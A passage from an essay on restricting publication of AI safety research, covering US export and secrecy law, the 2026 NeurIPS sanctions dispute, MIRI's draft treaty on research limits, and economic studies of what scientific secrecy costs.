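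Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can also order a patent applicant not to publish or disclose an invention, and can renew the order every year. The applicant gets no patent while the order lasts. According to Scher and colleagues, the government has imposed hundreds of these orders on inventions related to cryptography. George Davida was briefly under one in 1978 for work in that field. The power has little effect on academic AI safety research, because researchers seldom try to patent work such as jailbreaks.

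### The San Diego withdrawals and their consequences

Officials can also disrupt a conference without classifying anything. The Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers expected Soviet scientists at its annual symposium in San Diego in August 1982. Days before it opened, the Defense Department objected that authors had not obtained clearance for unclassified papers on research it had funded. Officials also warned that presenting some of the work could break export law. There was no time to review the papers properly, and authors withdrew about 100 of them.

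A panel of the National Academy of Sciences was already studying the problem under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, appeared that September. The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of Western technology, but that open scientific communication had contributed very little of it compared with spying, smuggling and legal purchases. It recommended leaving almost all university research unrestricted. The government could classify the most sensitive work, and should consider milder limits on the rest only if four conditions all held:

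- the technology was developing quickly, with little time between a discovery and its use
- it had direct military applications
- sharing it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near future
- the United States was the only source, or the other sources protected the information equally well.

For research in this grey area, authors would send the manuscript to the funding agency and the journal at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but could not veto publication.

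The fourth condition would exclude many AI safety results. A new jailbreak is useful immediately, but researchers in many countries look for jailbreaks and often publish them. Details of how a particular company protects its best model might satisfy all four conditions, since no one else has them.

President Reagan adopted the panel's general approach in September 1985 in a directive, NSDD-189. It says that the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research that scientists ordinarily publish, should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify work if national security requires control. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, still cites the directive in its guidance on export law. But NSDD-189 protects federally funded research, and AI companies pay for much of the work on frontier models themselves. The directive also leaves existing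 laws in place, including export controls.

The Defense Department tried to prevent a repeat of what happened in San Diego with a rule on presenting papers at meetings. Under the rule, in a copy hosted by the legal website Chan Robles, authors, organisers and officials are to begin consultations at least six months ahead. They should consider how sensitive the material is and who will receive it. NeurIPS 2026 opens on 6 December, so consultations would have had to begin by early June. That was a month after authors submitted their papers but more than three months before they knew which ones the conference had accepted, so officials would have had to read many papers that were later rejected.

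### What export law exempts

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US controls on civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. "Technology" here means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, unless the listener is a permanent US resident. Lawyers call this a deemed export, so a speaker can break export law by giving a talk at a US conference.

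Two exemptions keep ordinary science out of the system. eCFR's *Published* gives the current text of the first, 15 CFR 734.7, which excludes unclassified information from the EAR once it is available to the public with no limits on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough, as is unlimited distribution at a conference that the interested public can generally attend. The exemption also covers a manuscript that authors send to a journal's reviewers or the organisers of an open conference with the intention that the information will become public if the paper is accepted. Official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) confirmed that an author needed no licence to send such a paper to a foreign journal.

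The other exemption, 15 CFR 734.8, covers fundamental research before it is published. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. The researchers must intend to publish and be free to do so. A sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, or check that it does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. According to guidance from the University of California, the research no longer qualifies if the sponsor may withhold the results. Florida International University's *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* warns that even an unofficial promise to a sponsor counts as a restriction.

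These exemptions protect cautious authors less than careless ones. BIS states that once a researcher or company decides to keep a result restricted, the result can become subject to the EAR. A dangerous method posted on a public website is usually not subject to the EAR, but an author who shows it only to a trusted reviewer in London may have to check whether she needs a licence. Researchers keep the exemption if they voluntarily submit their work to the US government for review and then publish whatever it clears. The rule does not mention review by a conference panel or a foreign body such as the UK AI Security Institute.

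The government already makes exceptions to the exemption for published material. Some published encryption software remains under the EAR, as do certain published files that a machine tool can use to make a gun. Officials could try to add a similar exception for, say, a program that automatically removes a model's safeguards, but someone would probably challenge it in court. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over rules that required a licence to put encryption code online. A district court and an appeal panel agreed with him that code is a form of speech, but the appeal court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the courts settled the question.

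Separate regulations, ITAR, cover military technology and have their own exemption for fundamental research. Oklahoma State University notes that university research loses this exemption too if the researchers accept limits on publication. Other countries draw the line between exempt and controlled research differently, as the Dutch dispute over Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper showed.

### A closed AI symposium under export law

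Suppose a symposium in California admits 100 approved researchers from ten countries and forbids them to copy anything. Authors may put their most dangerous evidence in a confidential annex that only reviewers and participants see.

If a conference limits attendance so that the public cannot generally attend, a talk there does not count as publication and loses that exemption from the EAR. An older definition, which the University of California still quotes, treated a conference as open if all technically qualified members of the public could attend, and the regulations of that time also required that attendees be free to take notes. The exemption for fundamental research can still apply to a closed talk. If the researchers intend to publish everything in the talk and nobody can stop them, the information should stay outside the EAR.

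Authors who accept limits on publication lose both exemptions for whatever they withhold. The annex does not qualify because it is neither public nor intended to be. The redacted paper is unaffected because they publish it.

An embargo is harder to classify. An author who chooses to wait 90 days still intends to publish and can probably rely on the research exemption. If she has signed an agreement that lets an AI developer extend the delay, she is no longer free to publish. BIS says that results can qualify for the exemption again once all such restrictions have ended.

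An author who loses an exemption has to check whether the technology is on a control list, and most AI safety research probably is not. Unlisted technology can be shared without a licence, except with embargoed countries, with organisations on a blacklist called the Entity List, or for forbidden uses such as weapons programmes. The table applies these rules to five kinds of material.

| Material at the symposium | Do the exemptions apply? | Likely result |
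|---|---|---|
| A talk on a paper that is already online | Yes | No licence |
| A talk on a paper that the authors are free to publish next month | Yes, as fundamental research | No licence |
| An annex with unlisted details of a training method | No | No licence for most participants; one for staff of a company such as Huawei |
| An annex with laboratory steps for producing a listed pathogen | No | A licence for participants from many countries, including China |
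| The weights of a powerful unreleased model | No | Uncertain |

Losing the exemption can matter even for harmless technology. A Huawei engineer may listen to anything at an open conference, but a speaker at a closed one generally needs a licence to give the engineer any unpublished information that is subject to the EAR, because Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019.

A separate control applies to "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences, and to the technology for developing it. It could cover a method that an AI model has found for breaking into computers. But the control exempts people who share a vulnerability to get it fixed, so it should not prevent coordinated disclosure.

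It is unclear whether exporting the weights of the most advanced AI models requires a US licence. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, required one, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the control starts at 10^26 training operations. The rule exempts models whose weights are already public, and closed models weaker than the best public ones. In May 2025 the department told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But a year later GAO decided that this announcement was a rule that the department should have sent to Congress, and the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. A host that gave foreign reviewers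 a copy of a leading model would need legal advice. Letting them query the model on the host's own machines would avoid handing over the weights.

For most symposiums, the main burden would be paperwork. Each author's employer would have to classify the withheld material, and the organisers would have to know every participant's nationality and employer. The organisers could reduce this work by limiting annexes to the few papers that need them.

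### Sanctions and the NeurIPS dispute

Sanctions law can restrict who takes part in a conference, even a completely open one. Americans may not do business with people and organisations on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* states that peer review, editing and publishing count as services to an author, so the conference cannot accept papers from an SDN or from anyone it reasonably believes is affiliated with one.

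The 2026 handbook, which the neuroscience news site The Transmitter dates to 23 March, originally went further by linking to a government search tool that covered many organisations besides SDNs. This effectively excluded Huawei, a former sponsor of the conference, and the chip maker SMIC, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026). Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that NeurIPS had never explicitly tied submissions to sanctions before. The organisers say their policy is the same as in earlier years, so the duty presumably also applied in 2025, when fewer authors would have noticed it.

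Chinese scientific societies reacted within days. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy after*, from the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that on 25 March the China Computer Federation urged researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. The federation also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues, which many Chinese universities use to judge research. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped accepting applications for funding to attend and announced that it would no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in its own evaluations.

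NeurIPS apologised the same day. NeurIPS (2026) says it linked to restrictions "significantly broader" than those it has to follow because of a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers. Huawei and SMIC were on other US lists, which limit investment and exports, so the corrected rule should allow their papers. But CAST did not change its position. In April a researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that he was still unsure whether to submit, partly because his collaborators worked under different constraints (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026).

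The engineering institute IEEE made a similar mistake in May 2019, soon after the US added Huawei to the Entity List. It barred Huawei staff from reviewing papers for its journals, because reviewers see work before it is public. It lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. In both cases a scientific body restricted more people than the law required, and reversed itself only after a public outcry. A small closed symposium might make the same mistake unnoticed, because the people it wrongly refused would have no public rule to object to.

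### The MIRI draft agreement

The laws described so far were written for bombs, weapons technology and foreign enemies. In November 2025 the technical governance team at MIRI, which had started withholding its own research in 2018, published a draft treaty on AI research itself. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) until there is a safe way to do it. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades, and acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will to sign.

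The United States and China would lead the coalition. It would ban training any model using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would monitor training above 10^22. Inspectors would track the specialised chips that such training requires.

Scher and colleagues argue that limits on computing power would not last without limits on research. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, below the level at which monitoring starts. The draft lets people own 16 advanced chips without monitoring. Those chips would need about two years to produce this result with today's methods, but only three days with the methods available in five years.

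Article VIII therefore restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train powerful models outside monitored sites or to evade the limits on computation
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- better designs for AI chips.

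An international office would sort this research into two classes, controlled and banned. Researchers could continue controlled work, but their government would have to monitor it and make it available to the office. Banned work would be illegal, and countries could not fund, host, teach or publish it, so a government would have to stop a conference from presenting it. Article IX requires each country to set penalties and to provide a secure way for researchers to report a banned discovery made by accident. It also allows interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and permanent auditors in some organisations.

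Neither article mentions safety research, so how a safety project is treated would depend on whether it fits one of the four descriptions. The table gives a likely reading.

| Safety research | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding jailbreaks in existing models | Unrestricted | It does not make models more capable |
| Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon | Unrestricted | The same |
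| Studying how a model works internally | Unrestricted, unless it leads to much better training | The restriction depends on the effect on capability |
| New methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback | Possibly controlled or banned | They may also make models much more capable |
| Showing how a group could train a model secretly on scattered chips | Controlled or banned | It could help someone evade the agreement |

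The draft would therefore not cover the results that AI safety researchers most often withhold, such as working jailbreaks and the details of weapons tests, so conferences would still need their own rules for them. The draft would mainly affect disputed methods that improve both safety and capability, which conference screeners also find hardest to judge.

The omission matters because the agreement depends on safety research. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after the field has spent years successfully solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They also want experts to agree that the methods work, which experts can hardly do without reading each other's results. The article explicitly permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. An equally explicit clause for alignment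 research, with a procedure for doubtful cases, would make the draft more consistent with its aim.

The article also leaves open whether authors may publish controlled research. It requires only that governments monitor the work and that the office can review it.

### Scher's 28 ways to check compliance

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), Aaron Scher, the draft's first author, lists 28 measures that could help governments find out whether anyone is doing banned research. He does not discuss which research to ban.

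| Target | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, lie detectors, sting operations |
| Known organisations that could do banned research | 12 | Automated checks of computer code, resident auditors, monitoring of employees' computers, review of plans and papers |
| Chips that inspectors know about | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, screening what AI models are asked to do |
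| The spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Protecting existing methods and the weights of models that could do AI research |

Two of the measures would directly change how science works. Under pre-registration, high-risk organisations and researchers would submit their plans before starting a controlled project. Software could do most of the checking to keep delays short. Scher expects this mainly to stop people from doing banned research by accident. It would also leave deliberate offenders with fewer excuses, because anyone caught doing banned work would either have a mistaken approval or have avoided registration. The main difficulty is that nobody can reliably predict what a research project will lead to. Ethics boards for studies on people and clinical trial registration are existing models, although Scher thinks an automated system could be much faster.

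Under pre-publication review, the same organisations and researchers would submit their results before publishing, and officials would check that the work was not banned, again perhaps with automated classifiers. Scher cites the nuclear secrecy law and secrecy orders on patents as precedents. He notes that computer scientists sometimes work semi-publicly, for example by developing code in an open repository, and that people in high-risk fields would have to stop doing this.

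A conference that finds a paper hazardous can ask for changes, but under the treaty, a paper that fails review could be evidence of a crime. Researchers who feared they had broken the rules by accident might keep quiet, and officials would not get the information they needed. The draft's channel for accidental discoveries could prevent this, but only if people who used it were safe from punishment.

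Neither measure would catch someone who never submits anything. Scher cites a 2025 study in which Peter Barnett found that researchers had used fewer than eight advanced chips to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Laws would still have some effect, since most researchers don't want to commit crimes. Scher estimates that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. He ranks both reviews in the lower half of the measures for known organisations and expects more from whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and automated checks.

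Scher also warns that, without good safeguards, governments could use some of the measures on his list for political repression, to suppress legitimate research, or to spy on people more than the agreement requires. Well-meaning officials could also do damage by applying the rules badly. He considers whistleblowing fairly safe in this respect, but thinks other measures would need extremely careful design.

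### The case against a research ban

Some critics argue that stopping AI development would harm safety research. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), written two years before the draft, Nora Belrose argued that people learn to make AI safe by working with the newest models and correcting their mistakes, and that a long pause would leave them only older models to study. She also expected some countries to stay out, which would let less careful developers catch up. Scher and colleagues partly answer the first point by noting that today's models already have plenty of unsolved problems, including jailbreaks. To address the second, they would include every country, by force as a last resort. Their draft would permit cyberattacks and even military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is close or would be so dangerous will find this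 far riskier than the problem it is meant to solve.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole strategy of keeping AI knowledge from spreading. They argue that such controls are very hard to enforce, concentrate power in a few organisations and leave fewer people able to build defences. They would rather make society better at withstanding misuse. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be too cheap and too hard to defend against. They disagree partly because nobody yet knows how well defences will keep up with more capable AI.

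Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers, but they consider this a smaller danger than letting a handful of people control a superintelligence. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also raise again the free-speech question that the *Progressive* case left open, and it would affect many more authors than that case did.

Article VIII of the draft lets the international office redefine controlled and banned research as conditions change. Researchers may ask the office to clarify or move a boundary, but neither of the articles on research lets them appeal to an independent body. The voluntary scheme for cryptography papers in 1981 had an appeals committee, even though authors could ignore the scheme's advice. Under the draft, an author could go to prison for publishing after the office had ruled against them.

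## What restriction costs science

Rules that keep results secret also prevent other researchers from building on those results. This loss is hard to measure because nobody can count the papers that scientists did not write. Economists have instead studied events that suddenly cut researchers off from each other, such as a war or a hurricane. None of these events involved a restricted AI safety venue, and most of the studies measure what science lost but not any harm that secrecy prevented.

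### Losing access to other people's results

The First World War split the scientific world into two camps. Library stamps at Harvard show that a German chemistry journal that used to arrive 26 days after publication took about 500 days in 1917, and still took about 100 in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept Germans and their former allies out of most international meetings. It officially ended in 1926.

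Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this break to estimate the value of access to foreign research. They collected the papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930 and matched them with worldwide lists of university scientists. After 1914, the share of citations to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to citations of work from home. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall disproportionately, so scientists were probably unaware of the newer work rather than refusing to cite enemies on principle.

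To measure the effect on output, the economists compared scientists whose fields had depended on different sources. American biochemists had relied on the best research from the enemy camp, while American biologists had relied on research done in the United States. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. The loss was at least twice as large for scientists who had depended on the most-cited 1% of papers as for those who had depended on the top 3% or 5%.

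War disrupts science in many other ways, but the result held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, who did the most weapons work, and when they allowed for separate changes in each field and camp. They also found no sign in obituaries that scientists who relied on foreign research had died in greater numbers.

A restricted AI safety venue would do far less damage than the war and the boycott, which cut whole countries off from most of each other's new work. It would withhold details from only a few papers and could leave their main findings public. But the study's results suggest that the number of papers restricted is a poor measure of the harm. Restricting only 2% of safety papers could do great damage if those were the papers other researchers needed most.

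American patent secrecy in the Second World War is a closer match, because officials restricted individual inventions. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied a programme that issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, covering about one in 25 patent applications. Officials lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once in November 1945.

Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so Gross could not simply compare secret patents with open ones. Instead, he compared secret patents filed in different years. Their secrecy ended on a common date, so an invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. Among inventors without a government wartime research contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after he allowed for other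 differences between the years. The gap appeared in citations from inventions filed three or four years later and then faded. Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on invention for a time without suppressing the ideas permanently.

Gross also found that firms moved away from technologies in which they had received many secrecy orders, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and those without a government contract. He could not tell whether the firms had stopped inventing in those areas or only stopped applying for patents. The patent office began printing citations only in 1947, so the citation records are incomplete, but a second test that traced new words in patent titles gave similar results.

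Unlike most researchers in this field, Gross also checked whether the secrecy worked. After the orders ended in 1945, words that had first appeared in the titles of secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books, which suggests that the orders had kept the technology out of public view. He did not measure whether the secrecy prevented any harm. The programme was harsher than a scientific venue would be, since inventors could not refuse or appeal the orders and could lose the chance to sell what they had made.

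### Losing the audience

Restricting a paper can deprive readers of its details and, if its presentation is cancelled, deprive the author of an audience. The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting less than 48 hours before the start, as Hurricane Isaac approached New Orleans. The programme was already complete, so de Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, could follow papers that had been selected but not presented there.

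They assembled 29,142 papers from this meeting and a similar one in the Midwest, covering 2009 to 2012, and compared how each meeting's results changed in 2012, when this one was cancelled. For citations, they used only a fifth of the Midwest papers. The cancellation reduced a paper's chance of being cited at least once within four years by five to six percentage points. Of the papers from the cancelled meeting, 14.5% were cited, so on this estimate about 20% would have been cited if the meeting had taken place.

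The evidence is weaker for well-cited papers. De Leon and McQuillin found no significant effect on the chance that a paper had reached five citations after four years. When they restricted the two-year comparison to closely matched papers, the effect was significant only after they also allowed for differences between individual authors.

De Leon and McQuillin found that a conference most clearly benefited authors with little or moderate experience, apparently because presenting a paper helped them improve and finish it. Times Higher Education's *Tempest-tossed data show conferences’ impact* describes an early version of the analysis, in which newcomers and authors from lower-tier institutions gained downloads. For well-established authors, de Leon and McQuillin found signs of a different benefit, more citations from people in the same session.

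Conferences also create partnerships. Campos, de Leon and McQuillin (2017), in *Lost in the Storm*, estimated that taking part in a large conference raises a researcher's chance of later writing a paper with another participant by about one-sixth. People who missed the 2012 meeting formed more of their new partnerships within existing circles, though they did not write fewer papers afterward.

Closing a meeting should do less harm than cancelling it, because attendees can still argue about the work and meet collaborators. But if organisers choose participants by reputation, they exclude the newcomers who seem to gain most from a conference. Missing a conference may also hurt researchers more in machine learning than in political science. Political scientists normally present drafts that they later send to journals, whereas a paper accepted at NeurIPS is a publication that employers recognise.

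### The cost of rules and suspicion

Restrictions take up money and staff time even when they do not limit publication. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, two US laws tightened control over laboratories that work with listed pathogens and toxins. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared published research on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after these laws.

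After 2002, both fields had more papers, more authors and more newcomers, but each paper cost much more. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that anthrax researchers published an average of 17 papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and only 3 afterwards. The cost per paper rose from about $59,000 to about $333,000. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*, an announcement from the researchers' university, describes the rise in the cost of such research as roughly two- to five-fold.

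The laws probably do not explain the whole increase. The US government spent far more on biodefence after the anthrax letters, and new laboratories and staff cost money long before they produce papers. But the cost per paper leaves out some losses. *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* (2018) mentions abandoned projects, lost training and institutions that can no longer do the research. According to *Pathogen Security*, the microbiologists Casadevall and Relman suggested that the rules could even make society more vulnerable by hindering research on countermeasures.

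Despite these drawbacks, IAPS's *Catching bugs*, a paper that looks for lessons for AI regulation, judges that the American programme for controlling these pathogens has had a positive effect overall. The programme restricts who may handle a microbe rather than what researchers may publish, so its drawbacks are a poor guide to those of screening papers. They are more relevant to an organisation that has to guard dangerous files and vet everyone who opens them.

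Suspicion can reduce research even among people whom no rule covers. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) studied what happened as relations between the United States and China worsened from 2016. They followed students through online CVs and researchers through publication records, and compared each affected group with a control group. Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8% to 11% less productive and 10% more likely to stop publishing.

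Many of these effects began before the most concrete policies and extended to people with no professional ties to China, including some who were probably Chinese American. Flynn and colleagues therefore attribute the effects mainly to a hostile climate. Their study is a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, and they had to infer ethnicity from names.

Jia, Roberts and others (2022) examined the publication records of more than 113,000 scientists. They found that when the US National Institutes of Health investigated researchers' links with China, output fell among scientists who had worked with partners there, compared with those whose foreign partners were elsewhere. In interviews summarised in SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, scientists said they were reluctant to start or continue partnerships in China.

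Scientists in China also cited recent American work less after 2016, but those who had relied on it published about as much as before. They could still read most American papers online, which may partly explain the contrast with 1914. For an AI safety venue, it is more worrying that the fear spread so far, because a nationality rule or a clumsy investigation after a leak could drive away researchers the organisers would have been glad to admit.

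### Credit without publication

Researchers who withhold a result may lose the credit to whoever publishes it next. Joliot's team in Paris feared this when it rejected Szilard's plan for secrecy in April 1939. Six months later, with France at war, the team kept a result secret itself. It gave the French Academy of Sciences a sealed envelope containing a description of how an unlimited chain reaction in uranium might work. The Academy, which had long accepted such deposits, recorded the date and did not open the envelope until after the war.

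A sealed deposit requires trust in whoever stores it. The staff must record the date honestly and keep intruders away from a collection of secrets. A modern author can avoid handing over the text by publishing its hash, the string of characters that Bricman's scheme uses to hide test answers:

1. The author finishes the paper and adds a long random number to the file.
2. She calculates the hash of the file. A standard function called SHA-256 produces 64 characters, however long the paper is.
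3. She publishes the 64 characters under her name in a place that records the date and that she cannot alter later, such as a newspaper.
4. She stores an exact copy of the file securely.
5. When publication is safe, she releases the file. Any reader can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one.

The random number prevents the guessing attack that threatens Bricman's hashed answers. This protection matters most when the author hashes a short claim instead of a whole paper. If the number has 128 binary digits, a rival must try each likely sentence with up to 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) different numbers, which no computer could do.

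If the text matches the hash, it existed by the date of the hash, and a hash published under the author's name is strong evidence that she had the text by then. She cannot have changed it since, because nobody knows a practical way to produce two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

A match does not show that the result is correct or that the work is original. Anyone can hash a paper full of mistakes, and a dishonest reviewer could hash a manuscript that someone else had sent him. If a field has four open yes-or-no questions, an author can also publish 2^4 = 16 hashes, one for each combination of answers, and later reveal only the paper that turned out to be right. A conference could discourage this by keeping a public register of every hash an author files and requiring her to reveal all the texts eventually.

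Redacting a paper means it no longer matches the hash published earlier, as happened with the Megamos Crypto paper. The author can prepare for this by hashing each section separately, together with its own random number, and publishing a single hash of the list of section hashes. If one section out of ten is still dangerous when she publishes the paper, she releases the other nine with their random numbers, and only the hash of the tenth. Readers can then rebuild the list and confirm that she has changed nothing else.

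None of these methods gives the author much credit before publication unless someone qualified has read the work.

| Method | Who reads the work before release | What it establishes | Help to an author who needs a job now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed deposit | Nobody | These pages existed by that date | Very little |
| Published hash | Nobody | This exact text existed by that date | Very little |
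| Acceptance by a journal that delays printing | Editor and referees | The date, and that the paper passed review | Some, if the journal confirms the acceptance |
| Public statement by a confidential panel | Approved reviewers | The date, and the panel's opinion of the evidence | More, if employers trust the panel |

### Careers and the correction of errors

Restricting one paper does little harm to a senior researcher with fifty, but it removes half the public record of a doctoral student with two. The student may also be unable to describe her best work in a job interview. These problems could push young researchers away from dangerous-capability testing and towards subjects where they can publish everything, much as small firms left the technologies in which they had received many secrecy orders.

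Universities could help by letting approved examiners read a restricted annex to a thesis. A confidential panel could also write to an employer, with the student's permission, to describe and assess her contribution. Neither is as useful as a paper that other researchers cite, because any employer can see the citations. Laboratories and government institutes that want students to work on results they cannot publish should probably also offer them longer contracts.

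The economic studies provide little evidence about error correction, because they count papers, patents and citations, and a mistaken paper can collect many citations before anyone notices the error. An example with invented numbers shows how a small readership can delay correction. Suppose that readers have a 30% chance each year of discovering an error in an open paper, but a 5% chance if the same error is in a restricted annex. The average wait is 1 divided by the yearly chance, so it grows quickly as the chance approaches zero. Here it would be about 3 years for the open paper and 20 years for the annex. If five new papers a year relied on the result, about 17 would contain the error in the first case and 100 in the second.

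A venue can correct errors in restricted work sooner by paying a new reviewer to recheck important results after a year or two. It should also publish retractions, even if it cannot explain which step of a dangerous method failed.

Secrecy also hides negative results. If a laboratory finds that a safety method does not work but never reports this, outside researchers may spend months repeating the attempt. A short public note that the method failed would often be harmless and would save them that work.

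### Unequal access

Germany sent 70 mathematicians to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912. It sent none in 1920 or 1924 because the organisers did not invite them. In 1928, after the boycott ended, it sent 106. The organisers of the small Solvay conferences on physics made an exception for Albert Einstein, then a professor in Berlin, but he declined their invitation in 1924 because they had invited none of his German colleagues. Scientists who are exempted from a restriction because they are famous may therefore still stay away, and exempting them does not help the students who would have learned from the scientists still excluded.

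Excluding researchers from an AI safety venue could have practical as well as scientific consequences. For example, a researcher in an excluded country may be defending a hospital that runs the same downloaded model as hospitals elsewhere. If she cannot learn how an attack works, she cannot test whether her filters stop it, but an attacker who finds the method independently can still use it.

Students and independent researchers often have no employer who can vouch for them or keep files secure. A venue could let an established scientist sponsor them and let them read restricted material on a supervised machine. It could also explain each refusal and let them appeal to someone who did not make the first decision.

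Organisers have to guard against insiders who benefit from keeping others out. Gross points out that secrecy can help established firms by depriving their rivals of information. A laboratory whose staff read every restricted paper would know which defences fail, and could start its next project ahead of competitors who saw only the summaries. It would help to rotate the people who decide on admission and to publish how many applicants they accept from companies, universities and each region.

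### Exchange that would not otherwise happen

The studies mostly compare restricted science with open science, but for some AI safety results, the realistic alternative to restricted publication is that the authors tell nobody outside their organisation. A restricted venue that gives such a result even 20 expert readers adds to scientific exchange. In biology, Harold Garner described his genetic barcode for dangerous pathogens only in a report to a few agencies. A restricted journal might have found him reviewers and a somewhat larger audience.

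Gross's patent data offer some support for controlled sharing. Inventors with contracts from the government's wartime research office could ask permission to show a secret invention to others, especially military suppliers. Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on later citations to these inventors' patents, though it did for other inventors. This could mean that limited sharing preserved much of the value. But the contractors also had a government customer and worked on wartime priorities, so the permission to share may not explain the difference.

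The danger is that a restricted venue also attracts papers that their authors would otherwise have published openly. Let *v* be the scientific value of sharing a result at the venue, as a fraction of the value of publishing it openly. Suppose the venue receives *s* results that would have stayed private and *d* results that would have been public. It gains *vs* from the first group and loses (1 − *v*)*d* from the second, so science benefits overall when

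*s* / *d* > (1 − *v*) / *v*.

| Value of restricted sharing, compared with open publication | Private results the venue must attract for each open one it diverts |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 9 |
| 20% | More than 4 |
| 50% | More than 1 |
| 80% | More than 0.25 |

Nobody has measured *v* for AI safety research, and it surely varies. It may be high for a jailbreak that only a few developers can fix, since the venue can admit all of them. It is probably low for a general finding about how models learn, which might help thousands of researchers the organisers have never heard of. The formula also leaves out safety. Diverting an open paper that would have helped someone build a weapon may be worthwhile even at a loss to science.

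A private venue may receive few papers that authors would otherwise have kept private. The researcher who proposed a private hub for AI safety in 2022 came to think that people at large organisations would submit only what they would have published anyway. Organisers could test this by asking every author, at submission, what they would do with the paper if the venue did not exist. Some authors would misstate their plans to improve their chances of acceptance. But if most said they would post a preprint, the organisers would have good reason to send all but the most dangerous papers to an open conference.
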